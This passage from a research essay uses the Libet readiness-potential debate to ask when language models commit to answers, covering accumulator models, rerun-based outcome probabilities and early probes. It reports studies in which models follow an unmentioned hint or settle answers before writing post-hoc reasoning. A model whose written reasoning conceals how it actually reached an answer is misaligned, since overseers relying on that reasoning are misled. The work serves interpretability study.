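Suppose the rising signal in the 40-token example is the probability that the model would answer "yes" if asked at that token, with "no" as the only alternative. Software that always picks the more likely word will switch to "yes" after token 20, when the probability passes 0.5. A probe that measures the same probability with noise of 0.1 detects the rise at token 8. It leads by 12 tokens without detecting an earlier decision. A probe's lead is therefore evidence of an early decision only if it is longer than the difference in sensitivity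 alone would produce.

*Four common conceptual fallacies* gives the analogy of a computer that processes photographs. Some operations may need photographs with a longer exposure than others do, but take the computer no longer to run. Likewise, a written answer may need a stronger signal than a probe does without depending on a later event.

Investigators can reduce the mismatch by asking the model many times at each token and using the proportion of "yes" answers. With 25 independent answers, the noise in that proportion is at most 0.1, about the same as the probe's noise in the example. They should also count the tokens each instrument uses. If a probe reads a window of several tokens, they should date its reading to the last one, because the reading depends on all of them.

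*Estimating the Timing of Cognitive Operations With MEG/EEG Latency Measures* (Liesefeld, 2018) describes another approach, which takes a signal's onset as the point where it reaches some percentage of its own peak, such as 30%. In the 40-token example, this would on average put the onset at token 12 for both instruments. Rousselet objects that such measures always give a later onset than the earliest detectable difference, but this matters less when comparing two curves that have the same shape.

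The time of the peak can be estimated more precisely than the onset. In *Temporal dynamics of the neural representation of hue and luminance polarity*, Hermann, Singh and colleagues (2022) decoded the hue people were seeing, across changes in lightness, from magnetic recordings of their brains. The 95% interval ran from 35 to 355 ms for the onset and from 115 to 130 ms for the peak. However, Liesefeld warns that noise easily shifts the peak of a broad signal.

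An investigator could also calibrate both instruments on an injection at a known token, much as Libet used the skin pulse, and subtract any difference in their delays. But an injection is abrupt, and abrupt signals give the probe little or no false lead. If the state under study builds up gradually, this correction will be too small, and the probe will still seem ahead.

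## How accumulating noise can look like an early decision in the brain

Libet's inference would have a gap even if both instruments were perfectly calibrated. He and his colleagues treated the onset of the readiness potential as the moment the brain starts to bring about the movement. But they found that onset by averaging recordings aligned to the movement, which left out the times when no movement followed. Random fluctuations also produce a slow build-up when selected and averaged this way.

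Neuroscientists disagree about whether the readiness potential is a build-up of noise. On early-decision accounts, the brain commits to a movement about a second beforehand, around when the potential begins. On late-decision accounts, it commits only in the last fraction of a second, after the early part of the potential.

### The leaky stochastic accumulator

*An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012) states the late-decision account as a mathematical model. Participants in Libet's task know they have to move at some point in each trial but have no reason to choose one moment over another. The brain could raise activity in its movement areas close to the level that triggers a movement, and random fluctuations would eventually push it to that level.

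The model tracks this activity as a single number, x, which starts each trial at zero. At every time step it changes by

Δx = (I − kx) Δt + c ξ √Δt

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| I | a constant push towards moving, because the task demands a movement | 0.11 |
| k | the leak, or the rate per second at which x decays | 0.5 |
| ξ | a new random number at each step, drawn from a bell curve | varies |
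| c | the size of the noise | 0.1 |
| Δt | the length of a time step, in seconds | 0.001 |

A movement follows when x first reaches a threshold of 0.298. Without noise, x would never get there, because it would level off at I/k = 0.22, where the push and the leak cancel out. With noise, x eventually fluctuates around that level with a standard deviation of c/√(2k) = 0.1. The threshold is only about 0.8 standard deviations above that level, so x soon crosses it, but at an unpredictable time.

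The leak also sets how long a fluctuation lasts. If x is above its usual level, on average 61% of the excess remains after one second and 37% after two. Values close together in time therefore resemble each other, a property called autocorrelation.

Schurger and colleagues had 16 people perform Libet's task 50 times each, with a thumb press. They chose the model's push, leak and threshold to match how long participants waited before pressing, and the model reproduced the distribution of waiting times well, including its long tail. With the same values, they compared the model's average path to the threshold with the average readiness potential of the 14 participants who showed one. The two curves matched closely (r² = 0.96) from 3 to 0.15 seconds before the press. They left out the final 0.15 seconds, whose activity they attributed to carrying out the movement.

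The match is impressive because Schurger and colleagues did not choose the model's settings to fit the readiness potential. But many processes produce a smooth, accelerating curve, and the researchers say their results show only that the potential could reflect spontaneous activity.

### Why averaging backwards produces a ramp

If we shift a thousand runs of the model so that each crosses the threshold at time zero, and then average them, the average starts flat, rises slowly and then climbs faster towards the threshold. Every run is at the threshold at time zero because we lined them up that way. A few milliseconds earlier, every run is close to it, because x moves only a little at each step. A second earlier, the runs are more spread out and, on average, further below the threshold. Several seconds earlier, they have little in common except that none has crossed yet.

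The calculation is simplest if x has been running for a long time without stopping at the threshold, and we select every moment at which it equals the threshold θ. With m as its usual level, the average value s seconds before those moments is

m + (θ − m) e^(−ks)

With the published settings, this gives an average of 0.231 four seconds before the selected moment, 0.249 two seconds before, 0.267 one second before and 0.298 at the moment itself. After that, the average falls at the same rate as it rose. Nothing special happened at the selected moments. The slope on either side comes entirely from selecting high values of a slowly changing signal. Keeping only first crossings, as the model does, excludes runs that had already been above the threshold, which lowers the earlier part of the average and makes the final rise steeper.

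The start of the ramp therefore does not correspond to an event in any single run. If we restarted a run from its state one second before the crossing with new random numbers, x would cross at a different time, often seconds later. So in this model, commitment comes no earlier than the crossing. Schurger and colleagues compare the crossing to tipping the first in a row of dominoes. The rest will fall unless someone quickly removes one, so a late veto is still possible.

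They place the crossing about 150 ms before the press. Their participants reported feeling the urge to move 152 ms before the press, so on this account the brain's decision and the reported urge roughly coincide. Libet's gap between the two appears only if we date the decision to the start of the ramp.

### Testing the model's predictions

If the model is right, similar rises should occur throughout a trial, including when no movement follows. To look for them, Schurger and colleagues gave each participant a further 150 trials, in which a click sometimes sounded at a random moment and the participant had to press as fast as possible. If x was already high at the click, it was closer to the threshold, so the response should be faster.

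Among 13 participants, the voltage in the half second before the click was more negative for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third. Participants could not foresee the click, so they could not have been preparing for it. The researchers also excluded trials in which participants said the click had coincided with their own movement, and fast responses did not tend to come later in the trial.

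The 2012 model uses white noise, in which each random number is independent of the last. In brain recordings, slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones, with power roughly proportional to 1/f^β, where f is frequency. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, gave the model autocorrelated noise of this kind. The best fit had β = 1.4, close to the 1.34 he measured in the participants' recordings. The other fitted values were I = 0.1, k = 0.6 and a threshold of 0.1256. He also considered whether scalp electrodes pick up the noise entering the accumulator rather than the accumulated total x.

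If electrodes pick up the input, the early part of the readiness potential should be larger after short waits, because a strong input drives x to the threshold sooner. If they pick up the total, the early part should be larger after long waits. The recordings showed a larger early potential after short waits, which favours the explanation that electrodes pick up the input.

The second prediction was that after a longer wait, people would report an earlier urge relative to the movement. Schurger added a lower threshold that gives advance warning of a movement, and assumed that people judge when they felt the urge partly from the delay between x crossing the two thresholds. After a long wait, x tends to rise more gradually, so the delay is longer. Reported urges were about 12 ms earlier for each extra second of waiting, and the correlation had the predicted sign in 13 of 14 participants. But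 it was weak (r = −0.116), so waiting time explains little more than 1% of the variation in reported times.

Both tests reused the 2012 recordings, which limits how much they add. Gavenas and colleagues later looked for the difference between short and long waits in new recordings and did not find it.

### A control condition without movement

The most direct remedy for outcome alignment is to record comparable periods that do not end in a movement. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues (2026), in *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, did this with a slideshow of nature photographs. Before each photograph, participants saw a word indicating whether the trial was manual or automatic. On manual trials, they looked at the photograph for at least about three seconds, then pressed a button whenever they wanted to move on. On automatic trials, the slide changed by itself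 after a delay drawn from that participant's viewing times on manual trials. Participants therefore waited similar lengths of time for the slide to change in both conditions, but moved only on manual trials.

The analysis covered 15 participants with 350 to 1,400 trials each. The researchers used a classifier to distinguish manual from automatic trials based on half a second of scalp recordings, and moved this window forward in steps of 20 ms. They scored the classifier by the probability that it ranks a random manual trial above a random automatic one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

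The usual slow build-up appeared before button presses, but the classifier stayed near chance until shortly before the press. Its score reached 0.87 just after the movement began. The table shows when the build-up and successful classification began, in seconds before the press, by three methods.

| Method of finding the onset | Average build-up | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| By eye, using the last crossing of the baseline | 1.13 | 0.44 |
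| Point after which 90% of the area lies | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| First run of significant differences | 0.53 | 0.10 |

The main claim, that recordings predict a movement only about 0.1 seconds ahead, comes from the last method. A few unusual participants accounted for much of the earlier rise in the average score. For the median participant, the score stayed reliably above chance only from 0.02 seconds after the press.

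By every method, the build-up began well before the classifier could use it. This is partly because automatic trials also had a build-up, which began 1.01 seconds before the slide changed, judged by eye. Some of what looks like preparation to move may therefore be anticipation of the next slide.

Three more participants did a version closer to Libet's task. On manual trials they waited for an urge and acted on it, while on automatic trials they let their urges pass. The results were similar.

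### Why an earlier window is a poor control

Earlier studies had usually trained a classifier to distinguish the moments before a movement from an earlier part of the same trial. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues tried this on their own data, using the window from 3 to 2.5 seconds before the press as "no movement". The classifier began to succeed almost two seconds earlier than it had with automatic trials as the control.

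Such a classifier learns how recordings near an event differ from recordings further away. Aligning the runs of an accumulator to the event puts them all near the threshold at time zero, so high values mark the later window. The classifier can tell the two windows apart even if it can't predict from the signal at a given moment whether a movement is coming, because its data leave out the times when the signal rose just as high and fell back.

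Jeay-Bizot and colleagues confirmed this by simulating runs of the 2012 accumulator and, separately, autocorrelated noise with no threshold. They randomly labelled half the runs "manual" and half "automatic", so the labels carried no information. The comparison between labels stayed at chance, but the comparison with an earlier window rose steadily above chance for both kinds of data.

They attribute this to autocorrelation, since values far apart in time differ more than values close together. A routine step in processing recordings, subtracting each trial's average over an early baseline, adds to the problem. If a signal has variance σ², and its values at two times have correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is

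2σ²(1 − ρ)

Soon after the baseline, when ρ might be 0.9, the variance is 0.2σ². Much later, when ρ might be 0.1, it is 1.8σ², nine times as large. The classifier can then recognise late windows by their more extreme values, even if the average has not changed.

This weakens the evidence for two of the longest lead times in the literature. Fried and colleagues' classifier compared neurons' activity with their own activity earlier in the same trials. Mitelut, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice*, reported predicting movements several seconds ahead, but Jeay-Bizot and colleagues object that their comparison data came from the same trials as the movements.

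The artefact does not explain results such as Soon and colleagues' prediction of whether people would press a left or right button, because that study compared the two outcomes at the same time before the decision. Noise could still explain such results in another way, because a chance leaning towards one button would make people somewhat more likely to press it without settling the choice.

### What a failed classifier can show

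eLife published two reviews with Jeay-Bizot and colleagues' preprint. The first reviewer mainly objects that Jeay-Bizot and colleagues treat the lack of a significant result, with only 15 participants, as evidence of no difference. The classifier's average score was visibly above chance earlier than 0.1 seconds before the press, and the average recordings of the two conditions appeared to begin diverging about half a second before it. They reply that their classifier performed very well around the movement, but the reviewer points out that a classifier can detect a large signal there and still miss a small one earlier.

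A rough calculation supports the reviewer. For a participant with 350 trials, half of each kind, the standard error of a score near chance is about 0.03. A true score of 0.55 would often go undetected in that participant, although averaging over the group makes detection more likely.

The preprint's appendix contains stronger evidence that the classifier can miss real differences. Participants learned at the start whether a trial was manual or automatic, and had to remember this to know whether to press. When Jeay-Bizot and colleagues aligned the recordings to the start of the trial, the classifier could distinguish the two types while the instruction was on the screen, with individual scores peaking at about 0.65. When they aligned the recordings to the slide change, it could not do so until just before the press. The brain must have held this information throughout, so the classifier missed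 the difference for several seconds. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues accept that the scalp recordings may not have captured this information, and that an early commitment could likewise exist in individual neurons.

The reviewer also suspects that the processing added noise, for example by reducing 2,048 samples per second to 500, which is not a whole-number ratio. Another objection is that each score uses half a second of data, so the score at 0.1 seconds before the press includes recordings from as early as 0.6 seconds before it. This matters less than it might seem, because windows that end slightly earlier contain most of the same data but do worse, so much of the improvement probably comes from the last part of the window.

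Both reviewers question what the comparison measures. The second notes that the conditions differ in whether people move, which is not the same as whether they intend to. The first points out that early differences could appear even if the decision comes late, because a fluctuation starts moving toward the threshold before the decision. The study's failure to classify trials early does not settle when the decision occurs, and success would not have settled it either. The study's firmest result is methodological. A build-up can reliably precede movement on average and still be a poor predictor of whether a movement is coming.

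### Reporting on a fluctuating state

The experiment in which Gavenas and colleagues interrupted people with tones suggests that people can have something to report about the build-up before they decide, even if it is largely noise. When late presses were excluded, the size of the readiness potential before the tone did not depend on whether people said they had been preparing to move. A Bayesian analysis of the 20 participants with a clear readiness potential found the data about 11 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. But people rarely said they were unsure, and they were more likely to answer "yes" later in a trial, so their answers were probably not just guesses.

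Gavenas and colleagues simulated several explanations. In the first, activity fluctuates until an unconscious decision switches on a strong input, and people say "yes" if the tone comes after that. This predicts a larger build-up before "yes" answers, which the recordings did not show. The 2012 accumulator makes the same wrong prediction if people answer according to how high x is at the tone, because when x is high at the tone, it was usually high just before it too.

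The accumulator did match the recordings when the answer depended on whether x rose or fell in the 200 ms after the tone. Each random step is independent of earlier ones, so x's next direction is only weakly related to its earlier values. Gavenas and colleagues call this process dual-stage metacognitive access, because the tone prompts a separate process to monitor the accumulator and the answer depends on the result.

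On this explanation, people who say they were preparing to move have introspective access to a real state of their brain, but that state is a chance fluctuation and they have not made a decision. The fluctuation can therefore mislead researchers about when a decision occurred. Showing that an early signal is accumulated noise removes the evidence for an early decision, but not the evidence for introspective access. Evidence that people can access an early brain state also does not show that they had already decided to move.

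The answer may still be inaccurate. "I was preparing" overstates a random rise in activity, and the answer draws on what happened just after the tone, although the question asks about the moment of the tone itself. If Schurger's advance-warning threshold is right, people using Libet's clock would similarly date their urge partly from how a fluctuation rose.

The evidence for this kind of access is indirect. All the models match the recordings equally if people's answers have nothing to do with the readiness potential. Answers may instead depend on the strength of 12–20 Hz oscillations over the motor cortex, which was lower before "yes" answers, though the Bayesian analysis of that difference was inconclusive. The successful model also predicts that the slope of the voltage just after the tone should differ between "yes" and "no" answers, but no difference appeared, possibly because the response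 to the sound hid it. When Gavenas and colleagues tried Schurger's 2018 version, in which the potential reflects autocorrelated input, it wrongly predicted a difference before the tone under both ways of answering. The two versions of the accumulator fit different data well, and neither accounts for all of it.

### The case for an earlier decision

In *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023) argue that supporters of the accumulator have overstated the evidence for it, but do not reject the accumulator itself. No one has measured the fluctuations that supposedly trigger each movement, so researchers infer them from a model that fits averages.

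Descriptions of the model also tend to leave out the constant push. Bogler and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials with the 2012 settings and added up how much the push and the noise each contributed before the crossing. On average, the push contributed 0.7, much of which leaked away again, and the noise contributed zero. In the 2018 version, the push alone can raise x to the threshold, since I/k is 0.167 and the threshold is 0.1256. In the 2012 version, 52.7% of trials crossed within five seconds, before the average had levelled off, so in those trials x did not first rise to a plateau and stay there until a fluctuation carried it across.

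This corrects the common description of the model as driven by noise alone, but it matters less for the argument about timing. The noise contributes zero on average because its positive and negative values cancel out. But the push is the same in every trial, so it can't explain why one movement comes after four seconds and another after twelve, as Bogler and colleagues acknowledge. They also removed the push and lowered the threshold to compensate. The waiting times no longer matched, but the average still had the shape of a readiness potential, so the ramp does not depend on the push.

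The most serious challenge comes from a rival model with no noise during the trial. In the linear ballistic accumulator, chance sets x's starting level and rate of rise, and x then climbs in a straight line to the threshold. This model also reproduces the shape of the readiness potential and the long tail of waiting times. It predicts faster responses to clicks when the voltage is more negative, because x is then closer to the threshold. The time of the movement is fixed from the start, so rerunning the process from any later point would give the same result. The fits and the click experiment therefore cannot distinguish an early decision from a late one.

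The tone experiment might, because a straight-line rise predicts a difference before the tone whether people report the level or the slope. That argument holds only if people's answers depend on the readiness potential.

Recordings from inside the brain give early-decision accounts more support than scalp recordings do. Bogler and colleagues discuss a study by Murakami and others in which rats waited for a large reward and sometimes gave up. The activity of some neurons predicted how long a rat would wait, but mostly around the start of the trial or before it. *A brain-wide, trial- and time-dependent deterministic drive for self-initiated action decisions* (2025) reports recordings of single neurons in eight brain areas of mice. In all eight, activity predicted the time of an action up to several seconds ahead. The study attributes this to a drive whose starting value and rate vary between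 trials and whose rate increases within each trial. Noise made the timing more variable, but the drive could trigger the action without noise.

The simple accumulator also fits human recordings imperfectly. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, compared actions that people timed themselves with actions they performed when told to. Recordings varied less from trial to trial as an action approached, especially before self-timed actions. The accumulator could reproduce this only if its input noise was assumed to fall before an action, which suggests some consistent preparation. *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes* (2025) found that voluntary choices also form by gradual accumulation, but that the readiness potential over the left hemisphere looked more like a late stage of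 movement preparation than the accumulating signal.

"Noise" can also mean causes that no one has measured. Bogler and colleagues point out that a fluctuation might be truly random or only unpredictable to the researcher. If earlier activity elsewhere in the brain had already fixed the fluctuations, the movement's timing would have been settled before the threshold crossing, and the same average curve would appear. To find out when the outcome became fixed, an experimenter would have to return a brain to an earlier state and rerun it from there, which no one can do.

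## How sampling noise can look like an early decision in generated text

Experimenters can rerun a language model from any earlier point, which they can't do with a brain. Given the same preceding text, a model computes the same scores for the next token, apart from small rounding differences. The randomness comes from the software sampling a token according to those scores. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on the difference between a single pass through the network, which is deterministic, and written reasoning, which follows one of many paths the model could have sampled.

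Each sampled token stays in the text, so a transcript records the result of every random draw, whereas no one has measured the fluctuations in the accumulator model of the readiness potential. If two runs of a language model have the same text up to some token, they are in the same internal state at that token, unless a run included an injection. To reproduce the state of a run with an injection, the experimenter also has to save the key-value cache or repeat the injection.

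Sampling noise can still accumulate. A word chosen by chance makes some continuations more likely, and later words build on it, so two runs from the same question may end in different answers. An investigator who collects the runs that ended in "yes" will find that they leaned towards "yes" early on, even if nothing had settled the answer by then.

### The outcome probability

To measure this lean, an experimenter can stop a run at some token, let the model finish it many times from there, and count the answers. An answer's outcome probability at that token is the share of reruns that end in it, given enough reruns. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) estimated it from 128 reruns at each point. They call this probability the potential when the answer is correct, and the stability when the answer is the one the original run gave.

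The outcome probability has no average drift. Suppose it is 0.5, and the model is equally likely to write either of two words next. If the first word would raise it to 0.7, the second must lower it to 0.3, because the reruns already include both cases. In general,

p(t) = Σ P(w) × p(t+1, w)

where P(w) is the probability that the next token is w, and p(t+1, w) is the outcome probability once the model has written it. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) compares it to a fair game, in which a player expects to hold as much after the next round as now.

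Rerun shares have this property by construction if the reruns use the same sampling settings as the original run. Other measures of a model's leaning may not have it. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses departures from the property to measure how entrenched a model's beliefs are, meaning how well the starting belief predicts the direction of later changes.

Selecting runs by their outcome introduces a drift. Among only the runs that go on to end in the answer, the average outcome probability after the next token is

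p + V/p

where p is the present outcome probability and V is the variance of the next one over all runs. V is never negative, so the average never falls, and it rises whenever the choice of the next token makes any difference. Bachmann and colleagues prove that it cannot fall, using Bayes' rule, and say this reflects the intuition that written reasoning accumulates evidence. But their proof uses no facts about reasoning. The same rise appears in any random process sorted by its outcome, including runs that end in a wrong answer.

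### A fair walk that seems to have an aim

A walk starts at 5 and moves up or down by 1 on each toss of a fair coin until it reaches 0 or 10. From position k, the chance of ending at 10 is k/10. Of 1,000 such walks, about 500 step up to 6, and 60% of those, or 300, end at 10. The other 500 step down to 4, and 40% of those, or 200, end at 10. The 500 walks that end at 10 therefore have an average position of 5.2 after one step and 5.4 after two, while the walks that end at 0 average 4.6 after two. The two groups differ from the first toss, even though every toss was fair.

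Knowing the position after one step lets you predict the end correctly 60% of the time. Knowing that the walk has reached 9 raises this to 90%, but one in ten of those walks still ends at 0. The outcome isn't settled until the walk reaches an end, so predicting it better than chance is not evidence that it was already decided.

The same applies to a trained probe that predicts a model's final answer with 75% accuracy halfway through its reasoning. Every run might have an outcome probability of 0.75 at that point, or half the runs might be settled while the other half are equally likely to end in either answer. Both cases give 75% accuracy, but we can distinguish them by rerunning the model many times from the halfway point. Reruns also show the highest accuracy a probe could reach. Later random draws can't affect earlier activations, so if 70% of reruns from a certain point end in "yes",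 no probe reading that point can be right more than 70% of the time. If a probe seems to exceed this limit by more than sampling error, that indicates a mistake in the analysis.

The outcome probability changes much less smoothly in individual runs than it does on average. Bachmann and colleagues divided correct solutions to competition mathematics problems into 20 chunks and measured the outcome probability after each. Depending on the model, only 15% to 45% of the solutions had no drop of more than 10 percentage points from one chunk to the next. In up to 20%, the outcome probability was still below 5% at the second-to-last point, and the model usually reached the correct answer by guessing. Their proof concerns only the average, so the drops do not contradict it, although Bachmann and colleagues describe them as going against it.

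### Dating a commitment by looking back

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, tried to find when a model's answer becomes stable. They had Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, fill in short templates. In the main task, the model adds four numbers in stages, writes whether the total is even or odd, and ends with "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". At every token before the verdict, they calculated the log-odds

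δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities that the model would continue from that point with text giving each verdict. When δ is 2, "yes" has 88% of the probability that the two verdicts share.

The commitment time is the earliest token at which δ favours the model's eventual verdict by at least 2 and after which the favoured verdict never changes. The lead, which is the number of tokens from there to the verdict, averaged 17 to 31 in four versions of the task. In the version with the longest lead, the model compared two sums and sometimes got the answer wrong. Eight of those wrong runs also had a commitment time, on average 19 tokens before the verdict, so the measure tracks the verdict the model will write, whether or not it is correct.

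An investigator has to see the whole run to check that the favoured verdict never changes. Other studies also date commitment by looking back. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses the earliest point after which an agent's preferred move stays the same. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) requires the answer to remain correct at every later checkpoint. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examines only questions that a model got wrong, and concludes that the model settles on the wrong option after a quarter of its reasoning. In runs selected because they ended wrong, support for the wrong option would rise on average even if it changed purely by chance.

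Looking back from a final answer can make it seem to have been decided early even when it wasn't. Suppose a random walk starts at zero and takes 40 steps, each equally likely to go up or down by one. The answer is "yes" if the walk ends above zero and "no" if it ends below, with a coin toss for ties. Counting the start as a visit, the last visit to zero comes at step 20 on average, because it is as likely to fall a given distance before the middle as after it. The favoured answer therefore stays the same for the last 20 steps on average. About one walk in eight never returns to zero, so its answer would seem decided from the first step. But if a walk last visits zero at step 20 and then moves to +1, rerunning it from there with new random steps gives "yes" only 59% of the time.

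Requiring a margin reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If δ gave the true outcome probability, 12% of the runs that reached 88% for one answer would end in the other, and up to 24% would fall back to even odds at some point. A retrospective definition of the decision point excludes those crossings and counts only the ones that happened to last.

The walk shows that a positive lead alone does not establish an early decision, but it does not refute Zhang and colleagues' measurements. They used greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most likely token, so their runs had no sampling noise. The leads also persisted with a much larger margin. And they tested rules that predict the verdict using only the text so far. The table gives mean leads in tokens and the share of runs in which each rule's prediction matched the model's verdict. The replication used stricter templates.

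| Task | Lead, margin of 2 | Lead, margin of 8 | Simple forward rule | Lead in replication | Tuned forward rule, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 17.4 | 13.7 | 52% | 3.5 | 100% |
| Parity, prompt reworded | 19.7 | 15.3 | 52% | 4.7 | 100% |
| Parity, other answer words | 17.2 | 16.2 | 51% | 4.2 | 97% |
| Comparing two sums | 31.1 | 20.8 | 95% | 13.7 | 89% |

The simple rule stopped as soon as δ reached 2 in either direction and the last three readings, or all of them if there were fewer, had the same sign. On the parity tasks, it stopped almost immediately and was right about half the time. If δ reflected the probability of the outcome, the rule should have been right at least 88% of the time, so early values of δ were not reliable forecasts.

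Zhang and colleagues chose the tuned rules' settings on some runs and tested the rules on 19 to 29 others per task. The rules stopped 6 to 18 tokens before the verdict on average and were usually right. This is evidence that the verdict is predictable before the model writes it. However, each rule stopped only once the model was between 35% and 75% of the way through, when it had already written part of the calculation.

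The template may explain much of the parity lead. The model writes the total, then "even" or "odd", then the verdict. By a rough count, the total comes about ten tokens before the verdict, and the median lead was also ten tokens. The log-odds may therefore settle once the total is in the context. The comparison task is better evidence of an early answer, because the simple rule stopped near the first token and was still right 95% of the time. That figure would be weaker evidence if most runs had the same verdict.

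Reruns also can't test for early commitment under greedy decoding. A rerun from any point reproduces the same text, so every run would count as committed before its first token. Zhang and colleagues prove that this result is a tautology, so they measured log-odds instead. They leave sampled text to future work.

### Rerunning from a saved prefix

When the software samples its tokens, rerunning the model from a saved prefix provides a control that examining a finished run does not. The experimenter chooses a token without regard to how the run ended, saves the text up to it, has the model complete that text many times with the same settings, and counts the answers. If the reruns give different answers, the outcome was still open at that token, even if the original run favored its final answer from there to the end.

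Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this token by token for GPT-3.5 on seven tasks. On one question, the reruns most often ended in the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, until token 34, when they abruptly switched to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some of these abrupt switches, or forks, occurred at tokens as minor as a punctuation mark or a space. Such forks suggest that a model may be deciding its answer as it samples each token, instead of planning it first.

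Estimating an outcome probability from a small number of reruns adds sampling noise. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) used 200 reruns per point on 100 multiple-choice questions and found that the outcome probability is mostly flat, with sharp changes at a few forks. With few reruns, the same curves look jagged throughout. The standard error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of reruns, so for an outcome probability of 0.5 it is 0.125 with 16 reruns and 0.035 with 200.

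Sampling noise can distort the measured time of commitment. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen models, with 16 reruns at every sixteenth token. They date commitment to the earliest checkpoint from which one answer keeps at least 80% of the reruns until the end. Suppose an answer's true probability is 0.9 throughout a 240-token run. In about two thirds of such runs, its measured share will fall below 80% at one or more of the 16 checkpoints, which makes the commitment look later than it was. A definition that looks back from the end of a run can therefore date commitment too late as well as too early.

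The same study found that models commit later at higher sampling temperatures. Commitment time therefore depends on the settings as well as the model, and studies that report it should also report the temperature.

Reruns can also show how an influence builds up in the text. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose 40 runs that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of the model's reasoning, and reran the rest 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they kept more of the reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual. Since the hint was gone, its influence had to come through the written words. But the runs were selected for ending in the hinted answer, so some of the increase would occur without any hint. Repeating the procedure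 on unhinted runs that ended in the same answer would show how much.

### What reruns cost and what they miss

The number of tokens needed is roughly

N × C × T / 2

where N is the number of reruns per point, C is the number of points and T is the length of the run. For a 1,000-token run with 128 reruns at each of 50 points, this comes to 3.2 million tokens. If the spacing between points stays fixed, doubling the length of the run quadruples the cost. A 10,000-token run with 16 reruns at every sixteenth token needs about 50 million.

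*Forking Fast* used 1.77 billion tokens for its 100 questions and two models. Bigelow and colleagues then cut this to an eighth, with only a small loss of accuracy, by spacing the points further apart and pooling neighbouring points between forks. But wide spacing can miss the forks. With 30 reruns per point, the average error near forks rose from 0.07 when they sampled every 4 tokens to 0.16 when they sampled every 16.

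It takes less compute to rerun each of many runs just once, from a fixed fraction of its length. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) found that the original answer returns more often when it is correct. This method measures how often the original answer returns across a set of runs, but cannot show whether the answer was already settled in any one run.

Reruns also need a token limit high enough to let them finish. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested a model that tended to recommend walking to a car wash, which leaves the car at home. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model seemed to settle on this answer less often when it reasoned first. But of the 35 reasoning runs that had not settled on an answer, 31 had run out of tokens before they finished reasoning. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the apparent benefit of reasoning disappeared.

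To save compute, many studies cut the reasoning short and force an immediate answer instead of doing full reruns. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) did this after every sentence and placed the "commitment boundary" at the largest jump in confidence. It kept only runs in which reasoning raised confidence by at least 0.5. Every such run has a largest jump, so finding one is not evidence of a decision. The jump's size is more informative, and in one model, gpt-oss-20b, it was typically 4.6 times the second-largest.

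They also changed numbers in the written reasoning. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the changes came after the boundary. This supports a real difference between the two parts, but the comparison is uneven because the runs with early changes also lost all the later reasoning, where the model might have caught the error.

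A forced answer shows what the model would say now, while a rerun shows which answer it eventually reaches. If the model has a leading guess that further reasoning often overturns, it will consistently give that guess when forced to answer, but its reruns will split. If it is about to do a long multiplication that it always gets right, its reruns will agree even though it hasn't yet worked out the product and a forced answer would be wrong. Split reruns are therefore strong evidence against an early decision, but agreement may only mean that the model reliably solves the problem.

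## What it shows when a probe finds the answer early

Reruns use only a model's outputs, so they cannot show whether an answer was already present in its activations. Several research groups have used probes to look for it there, and some conclude that models often choose an answer before they write any reasoning. Those groups rely on argument B, which treats an early internal signal as a decision.

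### The case for early decisions

Esakkiraja and colleagues used a probe to predict tool calls from activations just before the reasoning in two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They scored the probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random run with a tool call above a random run without one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, the AUC was above 0.90 for both models, and above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark pairs.

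The AUC dipped when the model was about 5% of the way through its reasoning and returned to nearly 1 by the end. In more than 80% of cases, the early probe's prediction matched that of a probe at the end of the reasoning. In the rest, either the early probe was wrong or the model's leaning changed as it reasoned.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave yes-or-no questions to five smaller models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Their probe used only the last token of the prompt, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They randomised whether option A or B meant "yes", so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter. Its AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

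They also tested whether answers depended on the reasoning by replacing it with either an ellipsis or a version that GPT-5 had minimally edited to support the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models, except for the gain in accuracy, which is an average.

| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy gained by reasoning | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, reasoning edited |
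|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1 point | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | none | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Judging sentences about sports | 0.81–0.96 | 9 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |
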